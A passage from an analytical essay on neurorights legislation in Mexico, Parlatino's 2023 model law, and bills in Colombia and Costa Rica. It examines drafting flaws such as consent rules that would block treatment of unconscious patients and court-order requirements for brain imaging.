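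The proposal cites Yuste once, in an endnote that directs readers to a recorded talk of his on the importance of neurorights. Four of its eleven notes cite an article by the legal scholar Ana Isabel Herrán Ortiz about whether Spain needs new constitutional rights. The proposal lists "logarithms", presumably meaning algorithms, among the technologies that may threaten human rights. It also states that Chile issued a secondary law on neurorights in 2023, although by Yuste's account Chile still had none in late 2024. This second error matters because the proposal offers Chile as a model, and Chile's experience suggests that the general law could take much longer than 365 days.

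They also don't explain why existing data protection law would not be enough. Mexican law already treats information about the most intimate part of a person's life as sensitive, which could well include brain recordings. Flores, Santillán and colleagues argue in *Neurodatos y Ciudadanía Digital* that current rules may fail to protect mental privacy and cognitive integrity as neural data spreads from health care into entertainment and, in early forms, digital identity systems. If they are right, a statute like Brazil's PL 522/2022 would solve part of the problem without a constitutional amendment.

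Sánchez Cordero presented the initiative to the chamber, which sent it to the Committee on Constitutional Affairs for an opinion. The committee does not appear to have issued one.

### A patient who consents to deep brain stimulation

The 2023 and 2026 amendments would affect medical treatment very differently. For example, a man with Parkinson's disease might agree to deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to electrodes in his brain. The pulses steady his hands by changing his brain activity, and they may also affect his mood.

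Under the 2023 wording, the operation might be unconstitutional even though he wants it, because the clause forbids technological changes to mental integrity and makes no exception for consent. His lawyer could argue that mental integrity means protection from unauthorised interference, so treatment he has authorised does not violate it. He could also invoke his right to health protection, which is in the same article. A court would probably accept one of these arguments, but until it did, every hospital offering the treatment would be taking a legal risk that a short consent exception in the clause would remove.

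The 2026 wording would let the surgeons go ahead under existing health law while Congress wrote the new one. Since that law must include informed consent among its principles, Congress could hardly ban the treatment for every willing patient. The law might also require, as Lagunes's bill does, that the man be told about alternatives and long-term effects and that his consent be renewable. If he began to doubt that his behaviour was his own, like the patient Yuste and Goering cite, he could decide not to continue.

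A strict ban has an advantage when consent is doubtful. A prison might offer an inmate early release if he accepts stimulation intended to make him less aggressive. Under the 2023 clause, the prison could not use his signed consent as a defense. Under the 2026 clause, the general law would have to determine whether a prisoner can consent freely in those circumstances, and a later Congress could change that rule by an ordinary vote. The 2026 text is still better for most patients.

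### Neurorights in the 2026 AI bill

The neurorights clause in the 2026 AI bill is broader. According to El Cronista, it defines neurorights as the protection of personal identity, mental privacy, cognitive integrity and freedom of thought from AI systems or neurotechnologies that may interfere with people's mental processes. The bill would also create a national AI authority to enforce the law, while the constitutional initiatives include no enforcement body.

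The definition covers AI systems that have no contact with the brain, such as a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to keep talking. This is the same problem as in Brazil's PEC 29/2023, and the AI authority would have to decide for itself where ordinary persuasion ends. The definition might also not cover the fatigue headset, which only records.

Congress has not settled its approach to AI either. In August 2026, Melgar's *Acumula la Cámara de Diputados pendientes en delitos cibernéticos, IA y reclutamiento* listed AI regulation among the Chamber of Deputies' unfinished business. The president's initiatives dominated the chamber's work in that period.

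## The Latin American Parliament's model law on neurorights

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, or Parlatino, brings together delegations from the legislatures of 21 countries and territories. In 2023, it added a model law on neurorights to the more than 110 non-binding model laws it had already approved. Yuste spoke at the seminar that preceded the neurorights law, but most of the rights listed in the law came from Chile's Senate.

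### From a seminar to a model law

Any of Parlatino's permanent committees can start a model law, as Borbón, Borbón and colleagues (2023) explain in *El preocupante clausulado de la Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos del Parlatino*. The committee debates, amends and approves a draft. The board can then reject the draft, send it back or pass it to the assembly, which adopts it by a majority of the votes present. Parlatino then refers the law to the member parliaments, which are free to ignore it.

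The seminar took place on 10 December 2021, less than two months after Chile's president signed that country's amendment. Parlatino organised it with the UN's economic commission for the region, UNESCO and the Chilean Senate's committee on future challenges, chaired by Guido Girardi, an early ally of Yuste. Parlatino's *Guía para la elaboración de la Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos*, a drafting guide from October 2022, quotes Yuste's speech. He told the seminar that the heads of the largest technology companies expected brain-computer interfaces to replace the mobile phone. He said this made misuse possible and that only Chile had regulated the technology. Walter Muñoz, a Costa Rican deputy who chaired Parlatino's human rights committee, presented the five neurorights.

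In June 2022, Parlatino's committees on security, human rights and health met jointly and approved the *Declaración con recomendaciones sobre la necesidad de introducción de los neuro derechos*. The declaration combines Yuste's list with Ienca and Andorno's and urges member congresses to put neurorights in their constitutions and statutes. The committees also asked for a model law that would deal with neuromarketing (the study of how people's brains and bodies respond to advertising) and with extortion based on data taken from the mind. The articles of the final law cover neither subject, although its glossary defines neuromarketing.

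A fourth committee, responsible for education and science, took over the drafting. Its guide of 14 October 2022 outlined six articles, none of which was a list of rights. The text that Parlatino later approved has thirteen articles and is dated 26 November, six weeks after the guide. Borbón and colleagues date the approval to June 2023, while a Colombian Senate report in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025) gives 19 and 20 May. The dates may refer to different stages of the procedure.

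### What came from Yuste and what came from Chile

Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos para América Latina y el Caribe* cites Yuste several times. Its opening definition of neurorights cites three web pages: a UNESCO article about Chile, a Chilean law faculty's news item about Yuste, and a page by Iberdrola, a Spanish electricity company. The annex quotes his seminar speech, draws on an interview with him to define cognitive augmentation, and lists the Neurorights Foundation's website among its sources. Neither the law nor the drafting guide credits Yuste or the foundation with writing any of the law's articles.

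The model law draws more on Chilean work. Its preamble names the Chilean Senate's studies as one of the law's main sources. The first five rights in Article 5 follow, almost word for word, a list that the drafting guide had copied from a 2022 book by Girardi's committee. The annex credits the same book with the wording that became the sixth. Yuste's ideas probably reached Parlatino mainly through Chile, since the foundation had worked with the Chilean Senate's lawyers.

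### The thirteen articles

Most of the articles are brief. Under Article 1, the law serves as a reference for legislators. Article 3 would apply it throughout a country that adopts it, and Article 4 commits countries to promoting neurorights step by step. Article 11 requires each country to adapt its other laws and institutions. Articles 12 and 13 cover the procedure for penalties and entry into force, but the law defines no offences and sets no fines.

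Article 2 makes the annex an inseparable part of the law. It gives those who apply the law wide freedom to take account of new technology, as long as they respect the annex's "philosophical and conceptual bases". The annex is longer than the rest of the law and contains six definitions of neurotechnology, five of them from Spanish Wikipedia. One covers any technology that can manipulate the brain, and another includes drugs. The annex calls its definitions inconclusive but requires readers always to use them, so a judge would have to choose among them.

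Article 5 lists seven rights. Items (a) to (e) are the foundation's five, with some additions. For example, the right to fair access extends to "cognitive development", which could simply mean schooling. Item (f) requires consent for interventions in the brain. Item (g) protects people from becoming the involuntary or uninformed subject of any process that could interfere with their thinking, including hypnosis and suggestion.

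Borbón and colleagues find the mention of hypnosis and suggestion strange and decline to comment further. The annex's glossary defines suggestion broadly, as influence on how a person thinks and acts, and gives as examples the media, music, a book, an amulet and advertising. A country that enacted item (g) with the annex would seem to forbid billboards, because passers-by do not consent to them. Parlatino's definition includes ordinary persuasion, whereas Brazil's PEC 29/2023 and Mexico's AI bill leave judges or officials to decide where ordinary persuasion ends.

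Articles 6 and 7 require each country to choose an authority and give it 17 functions. The authority would issue regulations, judge violations and impose penalties. It would also bring neurorights into schools and early childhood, train prison staff, promote constitutional reform and encourage the teaching of AI. Borbón and colleagues advise countries to consider dividing these tasks among existing bodies. This is sensible because the tasks require different expertise, and a health ministry, for example, knows more about implants than about early education.

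Article 8 makes the exercise of neurorights "general and obligatory" and guarantees them to every inhabitant at an affordable price, regardless of income. Borbón and colleagues ask whether this makes sense for cognitive augmentation, and whether a state that cannot yet secure basic rights should pay for healthy people to improve their memory. Read literally, the article would support a claim to subsidised augmentation, though the drafters may have meant only that everyone must respect neurorights.

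Under Articles 9 and 10, anyone could bring a fast court action against a public authority or private party whose conduct unlawfully harms or threatens their mental integrity or privacy, if no more suitable judicial route exists. The state would also recognise broad rights to reparation for harm from neurotechnology used on people who had not consented or had been poorly informed. Because a threat is enough for the court action, the haulage driver could challenge her fatigue headset before the company had recorded anything. None of the Brazilian texts gives her such an action.

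Borbón and colleagues welcome Article 9, though they point out that several countries already have similar legal actions, such as Colombia's *tutela*. They argue that Article 10 should make companies share the cost of reparation with the state. But Article 10 only requires the state to recognise the right to reparation. It does not specify who must pay, so a national legislature would need to decide.

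### Consent for an unconscious patient

Article 5(f) forbids any intervention in a person's neural connections, and any intrusion into the brain using neurotechnology, without that person's free, express and informed consent, "including in medical circumstances". The rule applies even if the technology can act without the person's own *conciencia*.

Clause 5(f) accepts consent only from "the person or user of the device" and has no exception for emergencies. If a woman were in a coma after a road accident and her doctors wanted to place a probe in her brain to watch for seizures, her husband's consent would not count. Borbón and colleagues conclude that the clause would stop beneficial treatment for every patient in her condition. They contrast it with normal medical practice, in which a representative decides for the patient or, if there is no time to find one, the doctor acts in the patient's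 best interests.

They rely partly on Joseph Fins, who was president of the International Neuroethics Society from 2021 to 2023. Fins co-wrote the 2017 *Nature* paper with Yuste and others, but five years later he called Chile's amendment vague and premature and advised other countries not to copy it. He is concerned about patients with disorders of consciousness, some of whom are aware but appear unresponsive. Neurotechnology can help doctors detect this hidden awareness and sometimes restore communication. Fins fears that strict rules on consent and mental integrity would hold back both, and he argues that discovering that a patient is conscious is itself a way of respecting her.

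There is some evidence that badly drafted consent rules cause this kind of harm. Borbón and colleagues cite Ruiz and other researchers, who reported in 2021 that a 2012 Chilean patients' law had limited research into neuropsychiatric disease. Critics said it excluded vulnerable people from studies of their own illnesses.

Fins was writing about Chile, whose amendment leaves the conditions for using neurotechnology to a later statute. His objection applies more strongly to 5(f), which sets the condition itself. The drafters may not have been thinking of coma patients. *Conciencia* can mean awareness as well as consciousness, so the last sentence may be about devices that influence users without their noticing. A court might also apply a country's general rules on who can decide for an incapacitated patient. But doctors should not have to wait for a ruling, and the drafters could have avoided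 the problem by mentioning legal representatives.

### A court order for a brain scan

Article 7.11 creates a similar problem for patients who are awake. It requires the authority to allow treatments that use brain imaging, or any other neurotechnology from which mental activity can be inferred, only "by court order and with the explicit and informed consent of the person". A surgeon who plans to remove a tumour may first want a scan that shows which parts of the brain the patient uses for speech. Because mental activity can be inferred from the scan, the patient would need a court order even if he wanted the procedure and his surgeon recommended it.

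The double requirement makes much better sense in an Argentine bill with nearly identical wording, 0339-D-2022, which would amend the federal code of criminal procedure and the law on serving prison sentences. A suspect or prisoner is in the state's power, so requiring a court order protects him from the police and prison staff, and requiring his consent protects him from the court. In prison law, "treatment" also commonly means a programme to rehabilitate inmates, whereas in Parlatino's text it appears to cover medicine in general.

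The 2022 declaration contains the same passage, just after recommendations on criminal procedure and evidence. Parlatino does not cite the Argentine bill in the declaration or the model law, so it is unclear whether one set of drafters copied the other.

Borbón and colleagues cite the Argentine bill as an example of good regulation because it addresses a specific danger. Courts can weigh an abstract constitutional right against public safety, and Ienca and Andorno accept that public safety may sometimes outweigh neurorights. A statute that requires consent in every case leaves a judge less room to override a suspect's refusal.

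The criminal provisions, Articles 7.9 to 7.12, also contradict the model law's preamble, which excludes criminal conduct and the assessment of certain kinds of personal evidence from the law's scope. These articles cover criminal procedure, evidence, court-ordered imaging and prisons. Article 7.10 even directs the authority to work to exclude evidence obtained by invading a person's mental processes. The contradiction probably comes from the change of committee. All four provisions repeat, almost word for word, recommendations in the 2022 declaration, which the security, human rights and health committees wrote. The education and science committee seems to have added the provisions to its own draft without revising the preamble.

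### Parlatino's case for broad wording

Borbón and colleagues advise countries not to adopt the model law, at least as it stands. They criticise its annex as well as its clauses. The annex has more than ninety notes, most of which refer to websites, press articles and videos. When they ran its 18 pages through the plagiarism checker Turnitin, 69 per cent of the text matched other sources. They stress that this does not prove plagiarism, since the drafters usually name their sources, but it does show that little of the annex is original analysis. Article 2 would make that material binding. The drafters also list a Chilean article that gives reasons not to legislate on neurorights, but they do not answer it.

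Parlatino says it wrote the law broadly because technology changes quickly and a detailed law could become a "straitjacket", and because a general text is easier for countries with different constitutions and institutions to adapt. Borbón and colleagues reply that broad wording creates ambiguity and that legislators would have to keep reforming the law. On the second point they misread Article 2, which is meant to let officials take account of new technology without an amendment.

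Parlatino's reasons justify leaving the choice of authority to each country, but not the clauses on consent and court orders, which are among the most specific in the law and would do the most damage in a hospital. They also do not explain the annex, since a law meant to adapt to new technology should not bind judges to a glossary from 2022.

In April 2025, Parlatino published its next statement on the subject, *Sobre la necesidad de brindar recomendaciones tendientes a proteger la indemnidad cerebro-mental*, a declaration by the same three committees that had met in 2022. The committees do not answer the critics. They claim that the model law "has begun to light the way" for national legal systems, but name no country that has enacted it. They list Yuste among the pioneers of the field, with Ienca, Andorno and Girardi.

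The committees' main proposal is an urgent court action called *habeas cogitationem*, modelled on habeas corpus, which protects people from unlawful detention. A judge could order immediate measures when someone endangers another person's freedom of thought or takes that person's neural data. The idea comes from the scholars José Manuel Muñoz and José Ángel Marinaro. The action resembles Article 9, the provision that Borbón and colleagues liked best, but the committees present it as a new guarantee and do not mention that article.

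### Bills in Colombia and Costa Rica

The committee report on Colombia's Senate bill 037 of 2025 cites the model law, as Lagunes's Mexican bill does. It lists the law with two other international texts on neurotechnology: principles from the Organization of American States and a declaration by the region's data protection authorities. The report uses Yuste's work much more than the model law, quoting his essay in the Kamanau foundation's book and adapting questions from a lecture he gave in 2021.

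Senator Carlos Julio González Villa, a clinical psychologist, introduced the bill on 22 July 2025. Three academics, led by the data protection specialist Nelson Remolina, had directed the drafting. In August the rapporteur, Alejandro Carlos Chacón, recommended that the Senate's First Committee approve the bill in its first debate.

The bill differs greatly from the model law. It derives principles for neurotechnology from rights already in Colombia's constitution, such as privacy and freedom of conscience, which is closer to what Bublitz and Borbón recommend. Companies would have to assess the effects on human rights before designing a device, and neural data would count as highly sensitive. The bill would ban artificial manipulation of the brain except for health care and research. It would also require the state to regulate augmentation with special caution, whereas the model law provides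 for fair access to it.

The Colombian drafters did not fully solve the problem of the unconscious patient. The health care exception would let doctors treat her, but Article 10 requires a person's own consent to collect their neural data. Read alone, the article would forbid the recordings her doctors need, unless other Colombian law lets a relative consent.

Costa Rica's bill 24.419 does not mention the model law. The Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Protección de Neuroderechos* (2023) would protect four of the foundation's five rights. It leaves out fair access to augmentation, but would require the health ministry to prevent arbitrary discrimination in access. This overlap is not evidence of Parlatino's influence, because the foundation had been publicising its five rights for years. In February 2026 the measure was still a bill, and the assembly's staff had just prepared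 a version with a first round of amendments.

Costa Rica's deputies noticed the problem of consent, and Article 2 allows third parties authorised by law to consent for a person who cannot. But Article 8 requires any intervention in the brain with neurotechnology, including a medical one, to take place with the "full awareness" of the person concerned. Article 8 would therefore appear to forbid the coma patient's probe even if a relative consented to it, and it might also rule out implanting a device under general anaesthetic.

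A model law should make national laws more alike, but so far there is little sign that this one has. In 2024, a year after Parlatino approved it, an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council still found national responses to neurotechnology disconnected and often incoherent, as Aniballi (2025) reports in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*. The two newer bills would not change that, because they differ in scope. Colombia's would apply to any company that uses neurotechnology, including the haulage firm with its fatigue headsets. Costa Rica's defines neurorights in terms of technology for therapeutic or medical purposes, so the same firm could argue that the law did not apply to it.
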